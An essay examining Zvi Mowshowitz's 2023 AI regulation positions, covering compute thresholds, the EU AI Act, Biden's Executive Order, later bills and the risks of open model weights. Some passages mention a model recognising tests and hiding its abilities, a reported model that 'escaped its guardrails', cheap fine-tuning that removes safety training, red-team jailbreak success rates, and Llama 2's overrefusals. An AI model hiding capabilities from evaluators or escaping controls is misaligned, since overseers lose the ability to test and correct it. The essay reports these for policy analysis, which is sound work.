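# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI policy positions in his 2023 weekly roundups

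## What did Mowshowitz want regulated in 2023, and what did he want left alone?

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, advocated new regulation for a single class of AI systems. He was an unlikely advocate because he founded Balsa Research, a think tank that has campaigned against American rules he considers harmful, including the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between US ports, and environmental reviews that delay construction. He also belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement centred on websites such as LessWrong, whose members study how to reason well and took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI.

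Mowshowitz began his weekly AI roundups in February 2023, after Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. In *AI #1* he collected transcripts of the chatbot's conversations and reactions to them. He wrote for readers new to the subject, called himself an amateur, left out most technical material, and put off the question of what anyone should do. Later posts have a table of contents followed by sections with recurring titles, such as "They Took Our Jobs", in which he quotes what other people wrote that week and answers them. He covered policy under "The Quest for Sane Regulations", a heading that recurs with small variations in *AI #13* and *AI #15*. The interviewers at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, introduced him as "a superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine". A drawback of his method is that most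 of his positions are quick reactions to other people's proposals, and occasionally to other people's descriptions of those proposals.

Several terms recur in Mowshowitz's arguments. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which takes little compute and can remove the model's safety training. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its learned numbers so that anyone can run and alter it; in 2023 he usually called this "open source". Licensing requires a developer to get government permission, which officials can withdraw, to train or release a model. A reporting requirement obliges the developer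 only to tell the government about a training run or computing cluster. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The Executive Order is President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023.

### The exception for AI

In 2023, Mowshowitz wanted governments to control how companies train frontier models in order to guard against existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humans. He wanted them to leave "mundane" uses of AI mostly alone. "Mundane" was his word for AI's everyday benefits and problems, such as productivity, job loss, bias and fake images.

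Mowshowitz made the point most plainly in *AI #12*, in May 2023, where he said that critics of regulation were right about nearly everything except AI. On AI, he thought, they usually ignored the possibility that the technology might kill everyone. If he saw no such risk, he wrote, "I too would oppose regulations". In the same post he rejected a comparison by the physicist Max Tegmark, who had likened leaving AI to the industry to letting biotech companies sell medicines without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Mowshowitz called AI "a special case" and said it would be foolish to treat almost any other product the way he wanted AI treated, though governments often do.

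A month later he gave a fuller argument while trying to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admired, had answered warnings about AI with what he considered very poor arguments. He suggested they might believe that public debate can only speed up or slow down progress in housing, energy, medicine and AI together. On that view, any warning about AI slows progress in all of them, and the resulting rules would favour established companies and burden ordinary uses without removing the danger.

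Mowshowitz thought much of this picture was true. If there were only one dial, he would turn it up as far as was practical, even for AI, because a richer and less fearful society would also make better decisions about AI. But he thought there was more than one. He noted that during the Covid pandemic, people who kept asking which measures worked had shifted policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings, even while everyone else fought over whether to have more or fewer restrictions. He offered the other camp a deal. People worried about extinction would campaign for building and growth everywhere else, and their opponents would help work out narrow, well-designed AI rules, or at least stop making bad arguments against them.

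Mowshowitz's position assumes that the risk is real and that governments can target it. He admitted that his argument gives no reason to regulate to a reader who puts the risk near zero. The second assumption is harder to defend given his view that regulators botch most of what they touch. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (March 2023), he answered that regulation's tendency to stifle progress, usually a complaint, might be useful here. This could justify a clumsy rule on frontier training, which would at least slow the development he feared, but not the many clumsy rules he saw affecting ordinary software in 2023.

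### An open letter with two worries in it

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter whose signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

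Mowshowitz supported the letter on balance, chiefly as practice in cooperation, but complained that it conflated two problems. The letter asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs, and whether humans should risk losing control of civilisation. He called fears of the first sort AI "safety" (his quotation marks) and gave the last the deliberately awkward name "AI NotKillEveryoneism". He wrote that both were serious and needed very different remedies. He assumed the letter combined them on purpose, since a pause in training was the only available step that laid the groundwork for dealing with either.

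The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Mowshowitz objected that no technology with wide social effects could ever meet that standard, which reminded him of how American agencies treat new drugs and nuclear reactors. He thought that if the signatories wanted a ban, they should ask for one. He would have required certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, plus published risk assessments before release. His version is narrower because it doesn't require proof that a model will be good for the job market. But nobody could be certain of containing a system much more capable than its predecessors, so on existential risk, the question he cared about, his wording comes at least as close to a ban as theirs.

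### IBM's "precision regulation"

In May 2023, OpenAI head Sam Altman, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified about AI before a Senate subcommittee. Altman proposed licensing for the most capable models. Montgomery recommended what IBM called precision regulation, in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that could do people the most harm.

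Mowshowitz thought IBM had its priorities backwards. The company wanted the government to restrict deployments, where the everyday benefits are, but not training models or assembling the chips needed for it. He summarised IBM as "in favor of avoiding mundane utility, against avoiding danger". He reported that when senators asked IBM's Montgomery which outputs worried her, she named misinformation.

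The summary is unfair to IBM if "danger" has its ordinary meaning. A faulty system that screens job applicants or informs a prison sentence can ruin lives, and rules on those uses are meant to prevent that. But under IBM's scheme, no official would look at a general-purpose model before somebody had chosen a use for it. That was the important omission if Mowshowitz was right about where the worst risk lay.

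### The European Union's AI Act

European legislators had started from much the same idea as IBM. Their draft AI Act centred on high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, biometrics and criminal justice. After the release of ChatGPT, which had many possible uses, committees of the European Parliament voted in May 2023 for amendments that also covered the large general models behind such products, which they called foundation models.

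Mowshowitz attacked the amended draft at length. He relied on a hostile commentary, quoting several paragraphs of it, and concluded that the EU was proposing "to essentially ban open source models outright". He also understood the draft to ban access through an API (which lets one company's software call a model on another company's servers), to require a new registration whenever anyone found a new capability, and to let third parties force governments to levy fines, all with worldwide reach. He thought the draft was incredibly stupid as consumer protection. In his view, it made some sense only if the purpose was to cripple AI development, and even then it overlapped little with the rules that would best address existential threats. He expected Microsoft and Google to negotiate a milder version.

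The Parliament's text supports only part of that account. It contained no licensing scheme for foundation models. Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and enter it in an EU database, and they made the assessment themselves. API access stayed legal. The members discussed it by name in the preamble and expected companies selling it to keep cooperating with the businesses that built on their models. People could complain to a national authority and challenge its decision in court, but they could not compel fines. The commentary was more accurate on open source. The Parliament exempted most free and open-source components but not foundation models, so a volunteer group releasing one would have faced much the same paperwork as Google, which is a heavy burden but not an outright ban.

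His complaint about which risks the rules targeted holds up better. The committees told providers to consider risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but did not list loss of human control over AI.

By November he was defending part of the same law. Negotiators had agreed on tiers, with transparency duties for all foundation models and stricter duties for the most capable. France and Germany then opposed any rules for foundation models, after lobbying by two domestic developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In *AI #38* Mowshowitz called tiers the obvious approach, even for someone who thought the tier containing GPT-4 should carry few duties or none. He feared that the EU would drop only this part, and so burden every ordinary use of AI while exempting "the one actually dangerous thing". His defense of the foundation-model tier was consistent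 with his attack on the Act in May, because he applied the same test both times.

The final Act, in force since August 2024, kept the tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Providers must also supply technical documentation, though open-weight models are largely exempt. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. Developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply; it includes loss of control among the risks to assess. In November 2025 the Commission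 proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses by more than a year.

Neither of his fears came true. Companies still sell API access in Europe, developers still publish open models there, and the Act does cover frontier models. It also covers many uses that he would have left alone.

### "Regulate applications, not technology"

The most common objection to his approach was that he had picked the wrong target. It came up repeatedly in the responses he gathered in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (November 2023). Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, argued that the place to regulate AI is the application layer, meaning the products people build with a model. Computers keep getting more powerful, he said, so a fixed compute threshold will sooner or later catch small companies, and governments tend to make reporting requirements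 heavier over time.

Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, added the example of combining a small object detector, a classifier trained to recognise ethnicity, and a gun mounted on a robot dog. The result would be a murderous machine that needs a tiny fraction of a language model's compute, so a rule about large training runs would not cover it. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, compared capping the compute that goes into a model to capping the size of databases or the number of transistors in a device (quoted in Willison, 2023). He preferred to regulate reckless uses of AI and monopolistic conduct by its suppliers.

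Mowshowitz had two main replies to the libertarian objection. First, he argued that if a capable enough model is widely available, its applications will follow. A system dangerous enough to threaten humanity does not need anyone to apply it to a product first, and with open weights, he added, telling people what they may not do with a model will not stop them. Second, he thought the objection recommended the more intrusive system. Policing uses of a general model would require checking every command anyone gives it for forbidden purposes, while overseeing training requires watching only large concentrations of computing power. He also pointed out that most of the Executive Order did deal with applications, and that only the part on future frontier models targeted the models themselves.

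Jérémie Harris, who works on AI security, made a simpler argument to Canadian legislators in testimony recorded at openparliament.ca. He argued that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which may serve health care today and space exploration tomorrow, so regulators who address uses one at a time are playing "whac-a-mole". Harris wanted rules on both models and uses. His position also answers Fan, because the robot dog shows only that rules on large models are insufficient, not whether they are needed.

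Ng's argument was stronger for the models of 2023. Mowshowitz agreed that existing models posed no serious risk to national security, so the claim that technology implies application did not yet apply to anything on the market. The harms people could then point to came from particular products and frauds. Mowshowitz's surveillance argument was also too sweeping. Regulators control medical devices and cars by holding the seller to a standard, without reading every instruction a user gives. The argument applies to a narrower class of cases, in which a private person asks a general model for help with something terrible and no seller of a specialised product is involved.

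By 2026 that class had grown, and Ng's position had moved a little. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that marked a large advance in finding security flaws in code. Engineers can use this skill to repair flaws and intruders can use it to exploit them, so a rule about applications cannot easily separate the two uses. Ng accepted that the risk was legitimate and endorsed a White House order under which laboratories voluntarily share frontier models with the government, a form of oversight based on what a model can do. He still regarded talk of human extinction as science fiction, and he compared overregulated AI to hair braiding, for which many US states demand hundreds of hours of training. Mowshowitz would probably agree about hair braiding, since he wrote in *AI #38* about occupational licensing as a way of creating cartels. He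 and Ng disagree far more about the size of the risk than about the faults of regulators.

The reply is sound for future models if they could pursue harmful goals of their own, or do great damage before their developers had sold them to anyone. A rule on applications would then come too late and apply to nobody. Whether companies will build such systems is the old disagreement about existential risk, which arguments about whether to regulate models or applications can't settle.

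### Where he wanted rules on everyday AI

Mowshowitz did not apply his distinction strictly. In *On the Executive Order* (November 2023), he called requiring AI content to be identifiable the "lowest-bar test" of a government's policy. The executive order only told officials to work out how watermarking might be done, and he noted that its definition allowed watermarks that people couldn't see, as long as a computer could detect them. Bindu Reddy, the head of Abacus.AI, said that enforcing watermarks would kill image-generating AI. In his survey of reactions, Mowshowitz dismissed this as hyperbole, saying the cost was small and would keep falling.

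He supported DNA synthesis screening even more strongly. Laboratories can order custom genetic material from commercial suppliers, and screening checks those orders for sequences that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The Order made screening a condition of federal research funding. Mowshowitz wrote "Yes, please," and thought the world would need such checks even if nobody ever built another AI system. Katie Link, who worked on health care at the AI company Hugging Face, worried about the effect on biological research, but he judged screening well worth the extra time and expense. Screening fits his general position better than labelling does, because the harm could be catastrophic and the rule acts on a few suppliers of a physical product.

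Mowshowitz wanted liability rules to be precise. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt had proposed five reforms for social media in an age of AI: authenticate all users, mark AI-generated audio and images, open platform data to users, officials and researchers, clarify that platforms can sometimes be liable for what they promote, and raise the age of "internet adulthood" to 16. In *AI #12* Mowshowitz opposed compulsory authentication and strongly opposed raising the age. He accepted the rest, but said the law should spell out what makes a company liable, since just declaring that liability exists somewhere helps nobody. He also distrusted lawsuits as a substitute for regulation. When one member at the Senate hearing suggested simply letting citizens sue AI companies, Mowshowitz thought this would either shut language models down or push users towards open-source ones, where there would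 be no one to sue.

He expected the Order's plans for displaced workers to turn into a "boondoggle" and thought its privacy provisions were all talk, but he praised its measures to ease immigration for skilled AI workers and wanted the same for every other field. According to a critic he quoted, the film studios' 2023 contract with the actors' union let the studios use a performer's digital double without consent in satire, docudrama and some other genres. In *AI #38* he wrote that the law should not allow this, and that showing people doing things they never did, without their consent, "seems very bad".

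## Why did he want rules tied to training compute, and where did he want the threshold?

Mowshowitz wanted rules to apply when a model is trained, so that they would cover frontier models and spare ordinary software. He explained this choice in March 2023 in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Training a powerful model is slow and expensive, and it takes expertise, good data and a very large amount of specialised equipment, so few organisations can do it. Every other step, he wrote, is "a relative cakewalk" for a rogue group. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta model whose weights were already in circulation. He also thought an agreement on any other step would be harder to police and easier for China or anyone else to ignore.

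Mowshowitz also wanted to act early because he doubted that testing a trained model was enough. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called ARC tested whether the model could pose an existential threat. Mowshowitz considered this little more than a useful rehearsal. OpenAI's final model was substantially more capable than the one ARC had tested, and within two weeks of the release the company gave it plug-ins, which connect a model to outside services. He added that a model dangerous enough to fail such a test would already have been unsafe to train, and that it might recognise the test and hide its abilities.

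In the same post, he accepted the objection that governments could enforce a lasting halt to training only through "extreme dystopian nightmares", and he had no idea how to avoid them. He later argued that overseeing training was the less intrusive option. These positions are compatible only because watching training is much easier than forbidding it, and he expected to need both eventually.

### Altman's licensing proposal

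At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that licensing should be mandatory, and he favoured a new agency to run it. He wanted licensing to apply only to AI above a certain level of power, so that it would not shut out small companies and open-source developers. He suggested measuring power by compute or, ideally, by capabilities. Senator John Kennedy raised the possibility of AI killing everyone and asked the witnesses what rules they would make. In *AI #12* Mowshowitz called Altman's answer the only clear one and the strongest in content, "although not as strong as I'd like of course".

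A permit to begin training almost has to be based on compute, because a developer can calculate it in advance. Capability is closer to what a regulator cares about, but a developer can measure it only once a model exists. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, the economist Samuel Hammond similarly argued that new abilities are hard to predict, so officials cannot regulate them use by use, and that a compute threshold is the light-touch way to single out the few laboratories that need special oversight. Mowshowitz strongly agreed and wrote that he knew of no viable alternative.

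Many people on Twitter accused Altman of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said industries end up capturing the agencies that regulate them. Mowshowitz thought this was true in general, "although in this case I'm fine with it". He doubted self-interest was Altman's main motive, and pointed out that Altman took no salary and held no equity in OpenAI.

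His tolerance of regulatory capture makes sense if capture only keeps newcomers out, since fewer companies would then be racing each other. But a captured agency would also be lenient with the incumbents, which were training the models he feared. He would have needed an agency that was hostile to new entrants and strict with OpenAI, and capture doesn't usually produce one.

### What the Executive Order required

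The Executive Order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It did not require licences. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over its safety test results. Until officials wrote a more detailed standard, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

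Mowshowitz summarised the regime as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us". He disliked its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, but thought the rules eminently reasonable. In *On the Executive Order* he concluded that the thresholds were well chosen, because lower ones would have seemed unreasonable and met more resistance, while higher ones would have had too little effect. He wrote that he had been arguing for a number like 10^26 rather than a lower one, and that people had to accept a real risk of setting the bar too high. When he commented on the Senate hearing in May, he endorsed the principle of a threshold but didn't name a figure.

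Mowshowitz's choice of threshold was mainly a political judgement. Nobody in 2023 could calculate how dangerous a model was from the number of operations used to train it, and he did not claim to. He wanted the highest threshold that would still matter and the lowest that people would accept, and he thought 10^26 operations met both conditions.

Mowshowitz thought the Order's one big mistake was its definition of AI, which covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked what would happen if a system generated its own objectives, and whether the definition included an automatic toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and judged it better than the government's. The overly broad definition did little harm to the training rules, because they relied on the narrower definition of a dual-use foundation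 model, most of which he thought was excellent.

Mowshowitz's only substantive complaint about the narrower definition was that it required "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers a model learns. He read this as a minimum of 20 billion, and thought a 13-billion-parameter model might well be dangerous enough to qualify in future. He would have preferred the definition to say that such models typically have tens of billions of parameters, and joked that the government should expect to see a lot of models with 19 billion.

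### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days if its chips ran at their theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that rate, the run would take 29 days. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy whom Mowshowitz quoted, estimated that such a cluster would have roughly 50,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and knew of no public information about one that large. The same cluster could have repeated the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, in 52 minutes.

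The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

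which is about 120 times below the threshold. Among the comments that Mowshowitz collected was one from Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, who said that regulation began "roughly two orders of magnitude" above such a model. That is correct, but Chintala gave the model's compute as 5 × 10^24. His figure is about six times too high, and would put the model only 20 times below the line.

The estimate also shows that the parameter minimum mattered little at first. A model with 20 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations only after training on more than 800 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many as in the example above. The minimum would have become a loophole if officials had later lowered the compute threshold to catch small, efficient models.

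Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that 10^26 operations would cost about $119 million on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and advised adding 50% for bugs and failed runs. His figures for a newer chip imply about $69 million. These estimates support Mowshowitz's reply to people who called the reports a burden. Mowshowitz said the reports cost very little compared with that much compute and asked whether anyone could point to a hard part. He added that if a developer couldn't assemble the information, he wouldn't trust it to take other precautions either.

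### Too high, or the start of something worse?

Some people who shared his fears wanted a lower threshold. A reader on LessWrong called his unreasonably high, even allowing for the flaws of real governments. The reader argued that reporting would barely burden developers and would show the government who was training what, and that many people gave a model at 10^26 a real chance of being dangerous within three to five years. The reader was badly wrong, though, in thinking that very few companies trained models above 10^20 operations. A single modern chip performs that many in about a day and a half, so a rule at that level would have covered students. Still, a threshold of 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would have affected only a handful of developers in 2023.

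Mowshowitz answered that if the rule had covered more than the major laboratories from the start, the reaction would have been much worse, and it would have been hard to get the Biden administration to accept it. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and noted that officials could change the threshold later.

Opponents of regulation worried about this. Ng had already warned that reporting duties tend to grow. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought the approach led towards the government "regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted "death by a thousand cuts", as agencies slowly turned voluntary guidelines into back-door regulation while Congress did nothing.

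Mowshowitz conceded to them that the slippery-slope argument was usually valid and was the right reason to worry about the Order, though he did not expect the reports to grow into an undue burden. He told Graham that the Order laid the groundwork for regulating computing power, and that nobody had found another way to stop developers from building dangerously capable AI too soon. That left only the terms to argue over, which he called "talking price". In the comments on his newsletter, one reader told him that steady tightening was "a guarantee". Another thought that opponents were right to fight while the rules were still mild, just as people worried about extinction wanted to act before AI became dangerous.

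The comparison is fair, and Mowshowitz's own plans strengthen it. He wrote that governments would eventually have to impose costly safety requirements or outright prohibitions on more capable models, and that interfering with AI capabilities was "the point". So the critics were right that he saw the reports as a first step. But he thought later steps would be a response to the danger, while they expected bureaucratic habit to drive them.

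### When the same compute buys more

When Ng objected to a fixed threshold, Mowshowitz replied that the number might need to come down. Each year, better algorithms and data would let developers get more intelligence from 10^26 operations, so models trained with that much compute would become more dangerous.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. Officials would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 1.25 × 10^25 three years after the Order, and to about 10^23 after ten, to catch the same capabilities as in 2023. Chips would also have become cheaper, so ever smaller organisations could afford a run above the threshold. Graham's fear therefore does not depend on officials overreaching. Anyone who uses a compute threshold to control a fixed level of capability will have to regulate more and more people, and Mowshowitz's reply to Ng implies this.

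Algorithms are only one reason why compute is an unreliable measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which generally favours using them, calls compute an imperfect proxy because some models that use a lot of it are harmless and some that use little are not. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, told ABC News in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) that the measure was already growing obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or give it more computing time for each answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international limit on training, acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the effect of this extra compute on performance is uncertain. This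 weakens the March 2023 argument, in which training was the hard step and everything afterwards was easy, because a check on training would miss any large gains in capability made later.

Agustin Lebron, in an email that Tyler Cowen published as *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order* (2023), predicted that the Order would spur research into learning more from less data and embolden OpenAI's competitors to build up to its compute threshold. Mowshowitz did not see why it would change anyone's behaviour. His view was the stronger one for a reporting requirement, because compute was already so expensive that developers had good reason to use less of it. But a ban or a strict licensing requirement above the threshold would give them a much stronger incentive to stay under it.

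### His forecast about models above the line

Mowshowitz predicted that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations that improved on its predecessors would "pose substantial existential risk". In March he had written that he was not all that worried about a model like the one he expected GPT-5 to be, and that AI was unlikely to be close to becoming an existential threat. Yet in the autumn he thought the next generation of models would plausibly cross the threshold. Either he had raised his estimate of the risk since March, or by "substantial" he meant a small chance of an enormous loss.

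Hammond wrote in 2023 that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations. No official count exists of the companies that have done so since, because the federal reports ended with the Order and developers seldom publish their training compute. The leading companies have almost certainly done so many times, since they now spend billions of dollars a year and a single run costs around $100 million at Clark's prices.

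None of these models has caused a catastrophe on the scale he had in mind, but that is limited evidence of safety. If each carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, ten of them would all avoid disaster about 90 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent each, they would do so only about 11 per cent of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence against a high risk per model, but hardly any evidence against a low one. There has also been at least one reported loss of control. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz quoted Representative Ted Lieu on an OpenAI model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" in an incident involving Hugging Face. Altman said that the model had been deactivated permanently. The incident makes loss of control easier to take seriously, but it does not suggest that the risk begins at 10^26 operations.

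### What became of the threshold

Donald Trump revoked the Executive Order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the steady tightening that Thierer predicted could happen. The modest threshold had not won the Order enough support to survive a change of president. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order, which Transformer, in *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, presented as a reversal forced by more capable models. Under it, developers give the government a preview of up to 30 days before releasing a frontier model, but they don't need a licence. The thresholds that trigger a review are classified, whereas Biden's was a number that anyone could check. Mowshowitz's post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior to Frontier* includes the objection that most researchers will not know whether the order covers the model they are training.

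California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in their definitions of a frontier model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards the total. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace such state rules with a national system. It again starts at 10^26 operations, but adds tests of revenue and of spending on AI development over the previous three years. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

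| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
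| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The tiers address Ng's concern about small companies, which would face only the lightest duties. But a developer has to pass both tests to move up, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model and had sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. Mowshowitz wrote that "day one is the most dangerous day" and saw a related flaw in Lieu's bill for emergency shutdowns, which exempted every new model at first because it relied on past revenue.

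The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors, whereas Altman had wanted to license the developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praised this arrangement because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law. The provision closest to Altman's revocable licence is an emergency power. If the Commerce Secretary found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for 90 days. Renewing the order would require a new finding. Otherwise, developers could train any model without seeking permission.

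The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) conflicts with Mowshowitz's 2023 view of which way the threshold should move. The bill would require a new Commerce Department official to review the threshold every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but would allow that official only to raise it. If smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. The Executive Order had let officials move it either way.

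Mowshowitz gave his first impressions of HB9925 in *AI #179 Part 2*, before he had read the whole bill. He called it "at least a real attempt" and described it as a national version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He disliked its permanent override of state law, for which he would want a lot in return, and noted that it did not require developers to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. He also worried that if the responsible official chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could. In September 2026, LegiScan's page *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

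## Why did he oppose releasing the weights of frontier models?

Mowshowitz thought that rules on training would achieve little if developers could then publish the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, correct faults, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, strangers hold copies and it can do none of these things, even if the model later proves to have an ability that nobody noticed. In *AI #27* (August 2023), Mowshowitz relayed a phrase for this, "irreversible proliferation", from Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce.

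Safety training doesn't last long after publication either, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it away. In September 2023 Mowshowitz said that doing this to Llama 2, Meta's newest open model, took $800 and a few hours of work. His rule of thumb was that releasing an open model also meant releasing a version, two days later, that does whatever its user wants. He knew of no way to prevent this, even in theory.

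Mowshowitz thought that leaving an ability out of a released model would delay others from adding it by only a few weeks. Meta had withheld its best coding model, but outside developers fine-tuned one it had published, which then solved 73.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. OpenAI had reported 67% for the original GPT-4, although the same developers measured 82% for the then-current version. He expected such models to do worse in real work than on tests.

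Once a model's weights are released, there is no company that can be made to enforce rules on its use. Meta published an acceptable use policy with Llama 2, but Mowshowitz had no idea how the company would enforce it. He gave the example of fake pornography. A government can make companies block such images, but that works only if it also bans open image generators. If it allows them, it must either monitor people's private files or accept that it will catch offenders only occasionally. Many people would accept occasional punishment for fake images, as societies do for most private misconduct. But occasional punishment doesn't work for harms so large that it comes too late, so his case depends on what future models can do.

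Mowshowitz argued that open models are less secure than closed ones, even though programmers often regard open-source software as more secure because many people can inspect and repair the code. Users want a security hole in their web browser fixed because it hurts them. But someone who exploits a model's willingness to explain how to make a weapon doesn't want that flaw fixed, and can keep using the old copy.

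### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Companies with up to 700 million monthly users could use it for free. In a review of Meta's technical paper, Mowshowitz rated it at 3.4 "GPTs", on an informal scale where GPT-3.5 scores 3.5 and GPT-4 scores 4. Human judges had found it about level with GPT-3.5, but he took that result as the upper limit of its real ability and marked it down for weak coding. He considered it the best open model but well behind the closed ones.

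Meta's researchers reported that the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of requests. Mowshowitz did not believe them, and doubted that two people could agree that often about which requests were harmful. In one of the paper's own examples, the safety-trained model refused to describe the taste of a dessert called "sex in a pan". Users of a version hosted by another company said it had refused to speak Arabic. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the paper gave the figure only for one dataset, which tested helpfulness. A model can score very well on one set of requests and still refuse many others that merely sound dangerous. Mowshowitz's examples showed that the figure was a poor guide to everyday use, but they did not show that Meta had misreported it.

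Another commenter noted that people could already download "uncensored" versions, and that harmless users would turn to them if a model refused too much. If so, overcautious training could make an open model less safe overall.

His criticism of Meta's red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, was more important. The testers kept finding ways around the safeguards, though Meta's countermeasures cut their success rate by about three quarters. They had apparently attacked the model only by sending it queries. Mowshowitz thought this was a realistic test for a closed model such as GPT-4, but not for Llama 2, since people would fine-tune it, often to get the forbidden output. This objection holds up well, because one inexpensive chip was enough to fine-tune the smallest version. Meta should also have tested what people could cheaply turn the model into.

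Even so, he called the release "both inevitable and harmless" for now. He expected open models to be useful in everyday work, and hoped that small accidents would alert people before large ones happened. He objected to the habit of releasing weights because each release strengthened the open-source ecosystem, spread the technology and, he wrote, helped move Meta towards more dangerous releases. He thought Meta might eventually release a model that people could make deadly, perhaps years later with better techniques, and that nobody would then have a good way to respond.

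### From a possible deal to a possible ban

Mowshowitz had seen open models as a problem of control since at least May. In *AI #12*, while condemning the EU's draft law, he mentioned crippling open source as a way a government might gain "points of control" over AI. Meta's plans made the problem more pressing. In August, someone who had been at a Meta social event reported on Twitter that the company had the computing power to train Llama 3 and Llama 4, wanted Llama 3 to match GPT-4, and would still publish it if it did. The attendee later apologised for making the remarks sound more callous than they were, but stood by their content.

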